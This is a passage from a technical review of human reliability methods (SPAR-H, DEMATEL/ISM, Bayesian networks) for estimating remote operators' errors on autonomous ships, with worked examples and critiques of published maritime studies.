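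A wrong base probability matters less for ranking improvements than for deciding whether one is worth its price. Suppose the true base is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Replacing a poor interface (×10) with a nominal one still removes nine-tenths of the errors, provided that the multiplier is right and no correction applies, so the analyst can still rank that change above one that halves the errors. But the new interface prevents 27 errors per 100 encounters with the higher base and only 9 with the lower one, and the shipowner needs that number to judge whether it is worth buying.

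The multiplier may be wrong too, since it comes from the same industry. Replacing only the base probability with results from a ship simulator would therefore be a partial solution.

### Do the factors really multiply?

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Handling dependencies among performance shaping factors in SPAR-H through DEMATEL method*, criticise SPAR-H for treating its factors as independent. For instance, greater complexity also raises stress, so applying the multipliers for both counts part of the effect twice. The SPAR-H manual rates the influence of available time on stress as "high", yet its formula applies both multipliers in full. Xu and colleagues reduce the multipliers according to experts' ratings of how strongly the factors influence one another.

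Even with the overlap removed, it is unclear how separate factors combine. In the fishing-boat example, multiplying 10, 2 and 2 gives 40, and an estimate of 0.40. Adding the increases instead gives 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 12, and an estimate of 0.12. The true probability might also be higher than 0.40, if people who can cope with either a shortage of time or a complex situation fail when they face both. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not actually multiply and call for more experiments.

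In the ferry experiment by Cheng and colleagues, boredom mattered only in combination with available time. SPAR-H can't represent this, because a "degraded" fitness rating for boredom multiplies the error probability by five whether the operator has two minutes or twenty.

### How much analysts disagree

Researchers have tested some of these methods against known error rates. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan asked 30 assessors to estimate 30 error probabilities using THERP or one of two other methods. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the measured values. Such estimates are useful for separating a likely error from a very unlikely one, but far too imprecise for choosing between two interfaces when one causes 30 per cent fewer errors.

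The later International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of nuclear crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Predictions for the same task often differed widely, and it was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts were responsible. In a follow-up study in the United States, teams using the same method still disagreed, partly because they understood the task and its difficulties differently. In the fishing-boat example, the estimate similarly depends on whether an analyst sees stress as a separate problem.

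The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods* compares methods with the commission's own list of good practices. A method can follow those practices and still give inaccurate probabilities, so the review can't replace a comparison with observed errors.

### Replies and the example of Petro-HRA

Defenders of these methods can reply that an analyst who rejects them still has to decide which errors to prevent first. Unlike a bare opinion, a written calculation at least shows the reasons for the decision, so a colleague can challenge the stress rating. Boring and Blackman, who don't claim that SPAR-H guarantees valid estimates, advise analysts to check results against operating history, other analyses and expert understanding of the task. Ships with remote operators have hardly any operating history, so this advice is difficult to follow.

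Developers have also continued to revise the methods. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer one from Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff.

Petro-HRA is the most relevant precedent for shipping, because its Norwegian developers adapted SPAR-H to another industry, offshore oil and gas. They replaced the eight factors with nine and defined them to overlap less. Stress became "threat stress", which concerns the fear of harm, and time pressure moved to the time factor. An analyst using these definitions would have less reason to count the short time twice in the fishing-boat example. An operator ashore is in no physical danger from the collision, although fear of the consequences could still cause threat stress.

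Petro-HRA leaves out fitness for duty, the SPAR-H factor that includes fatigue. A version for remote operations centres would probably need to restore it, because operators work night watches. Petro-HRA also keeps the base probability of 0.01. Its clearer definitions could help two analysts agree about the fishing boat, but the analysts would still need data from remote operators to know whether an ordinary misjudgement happens in 1 of 100 encounters or 1 of 10.

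## Mapping which factors drive the others

A confusing interface makes an operator work harder, and hours of hard work make the operator tired. If all three conditions raise the chance of an error, redesigning the interface may reduce errors more than its own multiplier suggests, because it would also reduce workload and fatigue. Some analysts look for such starting points with DEMATEL (Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory), a method from the early 1970s. Experts score how strongly each factor influences each of the others, and the method combines their scores into a map of the whole set.

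### From direct scores to total influence

Experts score every pair of factors in both directions, for example from 0 (no effect) to 4 (strong effect). Suppose a panel gives these scores, where each row shows the influence of one factor on the others:

| | Interface | Workload | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor interface | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Workload | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fatigue | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The analyst divides every entry in this score matrix, A, by the same number, s, to get the normalised matrix D = A/s. A common choice for s is the largest row sum, here 4, so the threes become 0.75 and the ones 0.25.

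The next step adds indirect influence. The interface influences workload by 0.75 and workload influences fatigue by 0.75, so the route through workload contributes 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. Multiplying D by itself does this calculation for every two-step route at once, D³ covers the three-step routes, and so on. The total matrix is the sum of all these terms:

T = D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing by s makes the terms shrink, so the sum is finite.

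The interface's direct influence on fatigue is 0.25, and its total influence, including indirect effects, is 1.00. The route through workload adds 0.56, and the loop in which workload and fatigue increase each other adds the remaining 0.19.

The analyst then adds up each row of T to get R, the influence that a factor exerts, and each column to get C, the influence that it receives:

| | Total influence on workload | Total influence on fatigue | R | C | R + C | R − C |
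|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor interface | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | +2.00 |
| Workload | 0.23 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 2.69 | −0.38 |
| Fatigue | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 2.15 | 2.69 | −1.62 |

R + C measures how involved a factor is in the whole system. R − C is positive for a net cause and negative for a net effect. Many papers call R + C "importance", which can mislead a designer. In this example, the interface has the lowest R + C but is the only net cause.

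### Sorting the factors into levels

Interpretive Structural Modelling (ISM) turns the matrix into a diagram, with immediate causes at the top and root causes at the bottom. The analyst draws an arrow from one factor to another only if the total influence of the first on the second meets a chosen cut-off. A factor goes into the top level if every factor it can reach by following the arrows also has a path back to it. The analyst then removes that level and repeats the test on the remaining factors.

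The cut-off changes the story that the diagram tells:

- At 0.5, the diagram is a chain. A poor interface raises workload, and workload causes fatigue.
- At 0.3, the arrow from fatigue back to workload (0.31) also survives. Workload and fatigue now share the top level and make each other worse.
- At 0.95, the arrow from workload to fatigue (0.92) disappears. The two look like separate effects of the interface, so a manager might conclude that a lighter workload wouldn't reduce fatigue.

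The panel's scores are the same in all three cases. In *Some equations to identify the threshold value in the DEMATEL method*, Ebrahimi describes the final grouping into causes and effects as fundamentally dependent on the choice of threshold. However, analysts who calculate R − C from the whole matrix, as in the table above, get the same values whatever the threshold.

### The nearest maritime studies

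Few studies apply DEMATEL to autonomous ships, and the closest ones don't examine remote operators' errors. *Operational risk identification of maritime surface autonomous ship*, by Li, Oh and colleagues, uses network analysis instead of DEMATEL to map causal relationships between operational risks. Li and Yuen didn't use DEMATEL for remote-control failure either.

In the closest DEMATEL study, *An evaluation of future skills required for smart ships' efficient operations*, Karatuğ (2025) asked six marine experts how 26 skills for working aboard highly digital ships influence one another. Cognitive skills had the highest R + C of the four main groups, at 13.50, and data monitoring scored 12.94. This suggests that the experts saw cognitive skills as strongly linked to the other groups, but not that better cognitive skills would prevent more errors than, say, better communication.

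*Risk analysis of human evacuation aboard passenger ships based on fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM-BN* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) is a more detailed example. The researchers drew up 25 factors from earlier research and accident reports, and five specialists settled the final list. Experts then rated in words how strongly the factors influence each other. The researchers used fuzzy sets to convert these words into ranges of numbers, so the experts didn't have to choose a precise number for a vague judgement. But the researchers turned each range back into a single number before calculating T, so the results include no margin of uncertainty.

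Crowd management had the highest R + C, 1.68, which came mostly from other factors' influence on it (C = 1.19) and less from its influence on them (R = 0.49). Severe sea conditions were the strongest net cause, with an R − C of +0.87, but ranked thirteenth by R + C. The ISM diagram has eight levels, with sea conditions at the bottom and passengers' failure to wear lifejackets properly at the top.

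The captain's decision to evacuate ranks second by R + C, yet it sits in a middle level of the diagram that has no arrows to any other level. Wang and colleagues say the factors in this level are only weakly related to the rest, but the matrix in their appendix gives the captain's decision an influence of 0.048 on crowd management and 0.049 on panic, both above their cut-off of 0.0399. The missing arrows therefore don't follow from the experts' scores, and a shipping company that relied on the diagram could overlook the captain's part in controlling a crowd.

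Wang and colleagues' cut-off also doesn't seem to match their definition, which is the mean plus one standard deviation of the matrix after adding 1 to each factor's influence on itself. The mean of that matrix alone is 0.062, so they probably used the matrix without the added 1s. Their stated rule would have given a cut-off of about 0.26 and probably removed every arrow.

Dynamic positioning is closer to a remote operator's work. A computer holds a vessel in place by controlling its thrusters, while an operator watches a console and intervenes if necessary. *Ensuring safety and reliability in offshore operations* (2025) applies fuzzy DEMATEL to the hazards of such systems and reports that human factors have the most critical influence, with an R + C of 6.14. But R is 2.88, so C must be 3.26 and R − C is −0.38, which makes human factors a net effect. This suggests starting with the causes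 of operators' errors rather than with the operators. The study also classes collisions with support vessels as a net cause (+0.29), although analysts more often treat a collision as the outcome to explain.

*Analysis and Management of Human-Based Risks in Ship Operations* (Yorulmaz and Susoy, 2025) uses the judgments of four Turkish ship's masters to compare eight factors behind human error on conventional ships. Inexperience had the highest DEMATEL weight, 0.141, and was the only factor that influenced all the others. Misperception of risk had the lowest weight, 0.110, which is a small gap for a panel of four.

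The same masters also rated how severe, likely and hard to detect each factor was. In the resulting ranking, inexperience fell to fifth, partly because it is easy to notice, while misperception of risk rose from last place to fourth. A factor can therefore drive many others without being the most dangerous one. Yorulmaz and Susoy list "unfamiliarity" separately from inexperience, so the strong link between the two may partly reflect overlapping definitions.

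### Accident records instead of experts

In *Hierarchical relationships analysis*, Feng, Wang and colleagues replaced expert scores with data from 1,294 accident investigations covering 2000 to 2019. For each pair among 31 factors, they measured how rarely one occurred without the other, compared with chance. They used these values as the direct scores in DEMATEL.

The two factors with the highest R + C were engine power and gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's size. Large ships usually have powerful engines, so each strongly predicts the other. Both were also classed as net effects, although a missed crew drill can't change a ship's size or engine power. Feng and colleagues warn against reading the result as causal and describe it as a statistical link across accident records. Using records removes the experts' subjectivity but still doesn't distinguish causes from correlations.

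Feng and colleagues' cut-off kept 120 of the 930 possible arrows between factors and left six factors with none. One of the six is seafarers' physical and psychological state, the factor closest to the "condition of operators" that experts ranked highly in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues. Feng and colleagues sorted the factors into levels twice, once starting from the top level and once from the bottom. A factor without arrows has no real level and falls into whichever one they fill first, so seafarers' condition appears as an immediate cause in one diagram and a root cause in the other.

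They also repeated the whole analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the accidents. The ranking of total influences was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.945 with the original. The levels were less stable, with about 0.75 agreement even after they grouped the four levels into three. This test shows how much the results depend on which accidents are in the sample, but not whether a factor such as engine power is a cause, even if it ranks first in every resample.

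### Why "net cause" is not a measured effect

When experts supply the scores, DEMATEL organises their opinions. It can reveal consequences they hadn't noticed, such as the strong route from the interface to fatigue, but it can't reveal that a score was wrong. To measure the effect of a better interface on fatigue, researchers would have to change the interface and compare the operators.

The values of R − C always add up to zero, as they do in the three-factor example. So unless every value is zero, some factors will be net causes and others net effects, even if the experts fill in the matrix at random.

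The label also depends on which factors are on the list. Suppose the panel adds the company's budget and gives it an influence of 3 on the interface and none directly on the other two. The interface's R − C falls from +2.00 to +1.25, and the budget becomes the strongest cause at +2.25, even though nothing about the interface or the operator has changed. Sea conditions were likewise almost bound to be a net cause in the evacuation study, since no crew can influence the weather.

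The numbers in T aren't probabilities either, so the interface's total influence of 1.00 on fatigue doesn't mean that a poor interface always makes operators tired. If the panel halved all its scores, s would halve too and T would stay the same, so the method can't distinguish a set of strong influences from a set of weak ones in the same proportions. Feng and colleagues use a different formula for s, which would give 5.66 in this example and reduce the interface's influence on fatigue from 1.00 to 0.51.

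Ordinary DEMATEL scores also don't show whether one factor increases or reduces another. A higher workload may increase fatigue but reduce boredom, and a panel could score both influences as 3. If boredom also makes operators tired, the two effects of workload on fatigue should partly cancel out, but the calculation adds them.

The matrix also has no place to record that one factor changes the size of another's effect, as available time did with boredom in the ferry experiment. An expert could score how much boredom influences available time, or how much available time influences boredom, but neither score would express that finding.

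### Using the map to correct SPAR-H

Xu and colleagues use DEMATEL to reduce double counting in SPAR-H. They took their ratings from the SPAR-H manual rather than from a new panel. The manual describes each factor's influence on the others in words, which they converted to numbers from 0 (no influence) to 9 ("high").

Experience and training had the highest R − C, at +1.52, and work processes the lowest, at −1.08. Xu and colleagues treat a factor with a high R − C as carrying more independent information, so they give it a greater weight. Because some values are negative, they first add 6.85 to all of them, which is the sum of their absolute values. They then divide by the largest result. This gives experience a weight of 1, stress 0.86, available time and complexity 0.72 each, and work processes 0.69. The adjusted multiplier is:

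adjusted multiplier = weight × original multiplier + (1 − weight)

In the fishing-boat example, the multiplier for barely adequate time falls from 10 to 7.5, the stress multiplier from 2 to 1.86, and the complexity multiplier from 2 to 1.72. The plain error probability falls from 0.40 to 0.24. In Xu and colleagues' own example, a nuclear crew trying to restore cooling, the change is much smaller, from 0.0513 to 0.0489.

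The SPAR-H correction for double counting lowers the estimate even when no factor has been counted twice. If time is short but every other factor is nominal, for example, the estimate falls from 0.10 to 0.075. A better correction would depend on which factors are adverse at the same time.

The size of the correction also depends heavily on the number added to make the values positive. If Xu and colleagues had added only 1.08, just enough to bring the lowest value to zero, the order of the factors would be the same, but the weight for available time would drop from 0.72 to 0.09 and the fishing-boat estimate from 0.24 to 0.03. They acknowledge that other formulas are possible and call their results more reasonable without comparing them with observed errors. To choose between 0.24 and 0.03, researchers would need to count operators' errors when time is short, when stress is high and when traffic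 is complex, separately and in combination.

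## Modelling the factors as a Bayesian network

A DEMATEL map can show that short staffing affects fatigue, but not how many alerts operators will miss as a result. Analysts can estimate this with a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. They can also work backwards from a missed alert to estimate how likely the watch was to be short-staffed.

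### Short staffing and a missed alert

Suppose a remote operations centre is short of staff on 30 per cent of its watches. Short staffing raises the probability of operator fatigue from 0.2 to 0.5 and of high workload from 0.2 to 0.6. The analyst draws arrows from staffing to fatigue and workload, and from each of those to a missed alert.

The missed alert needs a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for every combination of the variables pointing to it:

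| Tired | High workload | Probability of missing an alert |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.03 |
| No | Yes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 |

Fatigue alone triples the probability and a high workload alone quadruples it. Multiplying the two effects, as in SPAR-H, would give 0.12 for the last row. The analyst can enter 0.20 instead if tired operators cope especially badly with a high workload. A network can therefore represent how one factor changes the size of another's effect, which SPAR-H and DEMATEL can't.

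Only staffing links fatigue and workload in this network, so for a given level of staffing the analyst can multiply their probabilities:

| State of the operator | Normal staffing | Short staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Tired only | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| High workload only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

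With normal staffing, the probability of missing an alert is 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.03 + 0.16 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0256. The same calculation for short staffing gives 0.080. If alerts are equally common on all watches, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.0256 + 0.3 × 0.080 = 0.042, or about 42 missed alerts in every 1,000.

Operators are tired 29 per cent of the time and have a high workload 32 per cent of the time. Because short staffing causes both, they coincide 11.8 per cent of the time, and this combination accounts for more than half of all missed alerts. An analyst who left staffing out would have only the two separate rates. Treating them as independent would put fatigue and high workload together 9.3 per cent of the time and give an estimate of 0.038 for the probability of a missed alert.

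The analyst can also reason backwards, from a missed alert to the staffing of the watch. Short-staffed watches contribute 0.3 × 0.080 = 0.024 to the total probability of 0.042, so if an operator has missed an alert, the probability that the watch was short-staffed is 0.024 / 0.042 = 0.57.

If staffing were always normal, the probability of a missed alert would fall to 0.026, a reduction of 39 per cent. The reduction is less than 57 per cent because operators on normally staffed watches miss alerts too. This prediction assumes that the network's arrows represent real causes.

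### Filling in fewer numbers

The missed alert's probability table doubles in size with each two-state factor that points to it, because the analyst needs every existing row once with the new factor and once without it. Two such factors require four probabilities, ten require 1,024, and ten factors with three states each require 59,049.

Analysts can reduce the number of probabilities they need to estimate by adding intermediate nodes. Five factors might influence "operator's condition" and five "quality of information", and these two nodes would determine the probability of a missed alert. This takes 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 probabilities instead of 1,024, but loses some detail. If fatigue and illness both lead to a poor "operator's condition", the network can't represent that a blurred picture causes more trouble for a tired operator than for an ill one.

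Another shortcut, the noisy-OR, assumes that each adverse factor can cause a miss independently. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of avoiding a miss under each factor alone, then corrects for the background risk they share. With fatigue and a high workload together, the probability of a miss is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96 / 0.99) = 0.059, where dividing by 0.99 avoids counting twice the 1 per cent chance of a miss when neither factor is present. With this method, ten factors need only 11 numbers. But a noisy-OR is a poor choice if factors make each other's effects much worse. The table above gives 0.20 for fatigue and a high workload together, and replacing it with 0.059 would cut the overall estimate from 0.042 to 0.025.

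Belief rules are useful when experts give their judgements as grades. Suppose they rate an error's frequency, its severity and the chance that nobody detects it, each on a five-grade scale, which gives 125 combinations. A belief rule for one combination might be that if frequency is high, severity is average and the chance of missing the error is high, then the risk is "high" with a belief of two-thirds and "average" with a belief of one-third. If each rating counts for a third, the analyst can generate all 125 rules from those three weights. The risk is then a weighted average of the ratings, so a rare but disastrous error can receive the same risk grade as a frequent, trivial one.

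Analysts can also convert an existing fault tree into a Bayesian network. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a model of collision risk for autonomous ships that starts as a fault tree and becomes a network with fuzzy probabilities. The analyst does not have to draw the arrows again, but any cause missing from the tree will also be missing from the network.

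### An early model of operator and machine

Some of the groundwork was done on underwater vehicles, which survey the seabed on their own while operators plan and monitor their missions. Thieme and Utne, in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation* (2017), noted that existing risk models for such systems concentrated on technical faults and left out the interaction between operators and machine. The final node in their network is "human autonomy collaboration performance", which means how well operators and vehicle achieve the mission together.

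Eight factors directly influence the operator's performance in the network: trust, reaction time, procedures, fatigue, situation awareness, workload, training and experience. With two states each, the conditional probability table for performance would need 256 rows. Rather than fill in such a table, Thieme and Utne judged how strongly each factor influences performance and used these weights to combine standard templates. The method treats the factors as independent, although in their network trust, workload and training also influence situation awareness.

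A Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't show workload causing fatigue and fatigue adding to workload at the same time. Where the literature described influence in both directions, Thieme and Utne kept the direction mentioned more often. This rule is practical, but researchers may mention one direction more often because it is easier to study.

The input probabilities came from a case study of a university laboratory's underwater vehicles. The paper concluded that the two best ways to improve collaboration were better-trained, more experienced operators and more reliable autonomous functions with better situation awareness in the vehicle, but the model does not show that either is more effective.

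Abramowicz-Gerigk, Burciu and Smacki's *Human Factor in MASS Shipping* proposes a Bayesian model that covers the reliability of both the ship's master and the remote operator. Both matter on an IMO degree two ship, where either could take control.

### Probabilities from experts

In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used expert judgement to assess errors on degree-two ships. They first extracted nine collision-avoidance tasks from Chinese reports of collisions between conventional ships, then sorted the tasks into perception, decision and execution. The tasks ranged from monitoring traffic to checking that a manoeuvre had worked.

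Ten experts, seven academics and three ship's officers, then discussed how each task could go wrong if a remote operator took it over. The team identified 14 errors and rated each for frequency, severity and the chance of going undetected, the three ratings used in failure modes and effects analysis. Analysts traditionally multiply the three ratings, but very different errors can then have the same score.

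Zhou and colleagues let the experts spread each rating over several grades. The frequency of "confusing information provided by the screen", for example, was 38 per cent "high", 40 per cent "average", 20 per cent "low" and 2 per cent "very low". Belief rules in a small Bayesian network turned the three ratings into a spread of risk grades. The researchers converted this spread into a score from 0 ("very low" risk) to 100 ("very high").

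They used evidential reasoning to combine the errors in a stage, such as perception, into a score for the whole stage. This method multiplies the belief from each piece of evidence by a weight and leaves the remainder unassigned. Suppose a stage has two equally important errors, the first rated 80 per cent "high" risk and 20 per cent "low", and the second 60 per cent "high" and 40 per cent "low". With weights of 0.5, the first contributes 0.4 to "high" and 0.1 to "low", and the second contributes 0.3 and 0.2. Each leaves 0.5 unassigned.

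The analyst multiplies every pair of commitments. "High" receives 0.4 × 0.3 where both errors support it, plus 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.3 where one supports it and the other is uncommitted, for a total of 0.47. The same calculation gives "low" 0.17. The analyst then ignores the contradictory pairs and the uncommitted part, which gives "high" 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.17), or 73 per cent. This is slightly higher than the 70 per cent from a simple average because evidence that points the same way reinforces itself.

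The table shows the five errors with the highest scores and the one with the lowest:

| Error | Stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated interaction with the system and failed handover | Decision | 70.0 |
| Lack of emergency experience and errors of judgement | Decision | 61.2 |
| Confusing information on the screen | Perception | 52.5 |
| Poor seamanship and incorrect operation | Execution | 51.8 |
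| Failure to identify ships on the route | Perception | 50.6 |
| Operating the wrong ship | Execution | 21.8 |

Decision-making was the riskiest stage, at 58.7, ahead of perception (48.4) and execution (47.2). Zhou and colleagues call for clearer interfaces because poor coordination with the system scored highest. However, they also say that the operator may not understand the system or that the system may communicate badly, so the top score alone doesn't show whether to spend money on training or on screens.

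Zhou and colleagues' scores combine the chance of an error with its severity and detection, so a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of error. They also assess each error separately, so their model can't represent a factor such as short staffing, which raises several risks at once. The model can rank errors, but it can't predict the effect of adding an operator.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Averaging the three ratings for the confusing screen gives a risk of about 1 per cent "very high", 24 "high", 43 "average", 28 "low" and 5 "very low". The results table has almost the same percentages in the opposite order, from 1 per cent "very low" to 5 per cent "very high". Either the ratings or the results have reversed labels. If the results do, and this affects every error, the ranking is reversed and failed handover is the least risky of the 14 errors. The mistake may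 well be in the printed ratings, because failed handover seems too dangerous to rank last, but the calculation was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

*A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* also uses evidential reasoning and estimates a remote operator's reliability at 0.888, which implies failure in about one case in nine. The method lets experts express doubt, but if they all overestimate the same danger, the combined estimate will be wrong and still show little uncertainty.

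### Probabilities from accident reports

Fan, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Letting losses be lessons*, used accident reports to study cooperation between seafarers and machines in 64 accidents in restricted waters, half of them collisions. They counted how many times each of 16 factors occurred in each accident, so if poor communication contributed twice to the same collision, it counted twice.

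The network has undirected links and no conditional probability tables, so it isn't Bayesian. Each link joins two factors that had a positive partial correlation, meaning a correlation that remains after allowing for the other 14 factors. Some of these correlations were strong, such as those between communication and manoeuvring (0.49) and between decision-making and external disturbances (0.47).

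Decision-making had the most links, 11 out of a possible 15, and Fan and colleagues describe it as central to cooperation between humans and machines. But they counted every positive correlation as a link, however weak. If the factors were unrelated, about 60 of the 120 possible pairs would still have positive correlations by chance, and the network has only 67 links. Having the most links is therefore weak evidence that decision-making is central. When the researchers analysed only the 32 collisions, following procedures had the most links.

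The Dover Strait network is Bayesian but is based on even fewer accidents. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks* (Loughney, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 groundings and 10 collisions or contacts with objects from 2004 to 2020, though one passage mentions 37 accidents. It classifies the causes with a version of HFACS for passenger vessels, which adds conditions such as weather and traffic. Decision errors contributed to 12 of the groundings and 7 of the collisions or contacts.

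The network has more than 30 variables. A variable with five two-state causes needs 32 probabilities, which is more than the number of accidents, so Loughney and colleagues filled the gaps with expert judgement. Their 14 experts included ship's masters, pilots and vessel traffic operators, all with experience of the strait. Similarly, for technical factors, *A bayesian network approach to ship safety assessment* (2026) uses both machine learning and expert opinion to fill its probability tables.

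More accident data alone would not show whether a factor makes errors more likely. Researchers also need records of watches on which nothing went wrong. In the staffing example, 57 per cent of missed alerts happened on short-staffed watches, but only 30 per cent of all watches were short-staffed. Reports of missed alerts could provide the first figure but not the second. If 57 per cent of all watches had been short-staffed, the reports would look the same even though staffing made no difference.

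For the same reason, the probabilities in the Dover Strait network can't be the risk of an ordinary passage. Without any information about a ship, the network gives a 36 per cent probability of grounding and 41 per cent of collision. Loughney and colleagues put traffic in the strait at no less than 150,000 ships a year. That makes at least 2.5 million passages over the study period, and the data include 17 groundings. They suggest using the network for real-time warnings to ships and vessel traffic services, but it would first need data from safe passages, or almost every ship would receive a warning.

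### Do conventional accidents apply to remote operators?

Some causes of accidents could easily recur when ships are operated from shore. In one of the Dover Strait groundings, the tanker Ovit ran onto the Varne Bank in 2013 because its planned route crossed the bank and nobody noticed when checking the plan. The audible alarm on its electronic chart system wasn't working, and the crew hadn't reported the fault. A remote operator could also approve an unsafe route and ignore a fault in the alarm.

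Other parts of the accident depended on the crew being aboard. The lookout saw flashing lights ahead but neither identified nor reported them. On a crewless ship, a camera would have to show the lights, and the operator would have to be watching that ship at the time. The reports on conventional ships don't cover how often a data link delays the picture, an operator takes over the wrong ship, or two ships need help at once.

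Fan and colleagues extend their findings to remote operations centres and recommend training that combines decision-making with external disturbances. The suggestion is reasonable, but the accidents they studied provide no evidence for it ashore. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that conventional accident reports can't provide all the relevant factors, so they asked experts to consider what would change.

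The arrows in a network may transfer from a ship's bridge to a remote control room better than the probabilities do. Fatigue probably makes people miss alerts in both places, but there is little reason to expect it to do so with the same probability. To estimate new probabilities, researchers need data from people doing the remote operator's job, such as the simulator data Cheng and colleagues used to build their ferry network.

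### Updating a network during a voyage

An analyst can update the staffing network during a watch by entering new information about that watch, without changing the network's probability tables. At the start, the probability of missing an alert is 0.042. If a colleague calls in sick and leaves the watch short-staffed, it rises to 0.080. If the remaining operator then turns out to be well rested, it falls to 0.028.

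Gezer and colleagues, in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), used a Bayesian network to choose a ship's route. Their software tries many routes and queries the network at points along each one. The network's inputs include water depth, distance to shore, traffic, and how soon and how closely another vessel will pass. It returns the probability and likely severity of a collision or grounding if the ship reaches that point at the predicted time and heading.

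The planner turns severity into numbers, counting a catastrophic outcome four times as much as a critical one. It combines the resulting risk with the length of the route and the sharpness of its turns. It also rejects any stretch where the risk at any sampled point exceeds a fixed limit, so that a short dangerous stretch isn't accepted because a long one is safe. The planner calculates a single risk figure by treating collision and grounding as independent, although they share causes in the network.

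Gezer and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of a 36-metre research ship entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund. Each query took about 0.19 milliseconds, so the planner could make nearly 90,000 queries in the 17 seconds available for a new plan. In one demonstration, it produced three successive plans, changing the route as another vessel moved. It also stored the reasons for the risk at each point, and the researchers suggest sending the resulting map to a remote control centre.

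The network's probabilities may be inaccurate because Gezer and colleagues set its weights themselves and didn't calibrate them against accidents. They therefore use the results only to compare one place with another. The planner also doesn't account for the collision regulations, so it may pass another ship on the forbidden side. Its inputs include nothing about the people ashore, so it would rate a route that depends on a quick takeover as equally safe whether the operator was alert or exhausted.

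### How a wrong model can pass its tests

Researchers often check whether a network satisfies three axioms. Changing a cause should change its effect, the size of the change should match the strength of the influence, and changing several causes together should have more effect than changing only some of them.

Researchers also use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the staffing network, the probability of a missed alert falls from 0.042 to 0.016 if workload is never high, to 0.020 if operators are never tired and to 0.026 if staffing is always normal, so workload looks like the best target for reducing missed alerts.

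Checking the axioms and running a sensitivity analysis both compare the model with itself, so neither can reveal that its probabilities are all too small. If the analyst had made all four probabilities of a missed alert in the staffing network ten times too small, the network would still satisfy the axioms and sensitivity analysis would still rank workload first. However, the analyst would expect 4 missed alerts in 1,000 when the true number was 42.

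A network can also fit the data when one of its arrows is wrong. Suppose that short staffing and night watches always occur together, and that operators are tired because of the hour, not the staffing. The existing records could not separate the two causes, so the original network would fit them as well as a correct one. But extra staff would reduce only workload, not fatigue, and the probability of a missed alert would fall to 0.030 instead of the 0.026 that the original network predicts. A manager who relied on that network would overestimate the benefit of hiring.

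Zhou and colleagues report that their model satisfies the axioms, but their figures contradict this. Worsening the confusing screen alone raises the perception score by 4.89 points. Of the six possible pairs of the four perception errors, three include the screen. Only two of the six pairs raise the score by more than 4.89 when worsened together, so at least one pair that includes the screen raises it by no more than the screen alone. This may be a misprint. Checking the axioms might not reveal the possible reversal of the risk labels, because a consistently reversed scale could satisfy all three.

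Comparing a network with past accidents is a better test in principle. For the Ovit, which ran aground, Loughney and colleagues entered everything that investigators later established, including the crew's errors. The probability of grounding rose from 36 to 43 per cent, but the probability of collision rose from 41 to 49 per cent and so remained higher. When the researchers removed the ship's type and age, arguing that these matter little for a grounding, the probability of grounding reached 59 per cent. This result is less convincing because they removed the variables after seeing the network's first answer.

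Their other case was the cargo ship Saga Sky, which lost control in a severe gale in 2016 and hit a barge. The information available before the accident, including the bad weather, lowered the probability of collision from 41 to 31 per cent. The probability rose to 52 per cent only after the researchers added the master's errors and other findings from the investigation, so a warning system that needed those findings would have warned too late.

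Both accidents also happened during the period covered by the data, so they weren't clearly separate from the cases used to build the network. To check for false alarms, researchers would also have to test the network on passages that ended safely. Thieme and Utne planned to compare their network with real-world outcomes as one of five tests, but they had too little data to do so properly. They relied mostly on comparisons with the literature, expert opinion and similar models.

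A control centre could test the staffing network by recording 200 alerts on short-staffed watches. The network predicts about 16 missed alerts, whereas the version with probabilities ten times too small predicts one or two. Counting the misses would reveal the error in the probabilities, but not the wrong arrow from staffing to fatigue. The centre could detect that only by adding an operator on randomly chosen nights and checking whether the others became less tired.

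## An experiment on taking control of an autonomous ferry

To get error rates for their ferry network, Cheng and colleagues had 32 people supervise a simulated ferry and recorded whether each took control before another boat hit it. Some of the rates are based on only four people.

### Two boats in a canal

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built the ferry, milliAmpere2, to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The participants supervised a virtual copy, 8.4 metres long and travelling at 3 knots, from the university's Shore Control Lab. According to *NTNU Shore Control Lab*, researchers can use the lab's simulator to create high-risk situations and can observe and record the operators as they respond.

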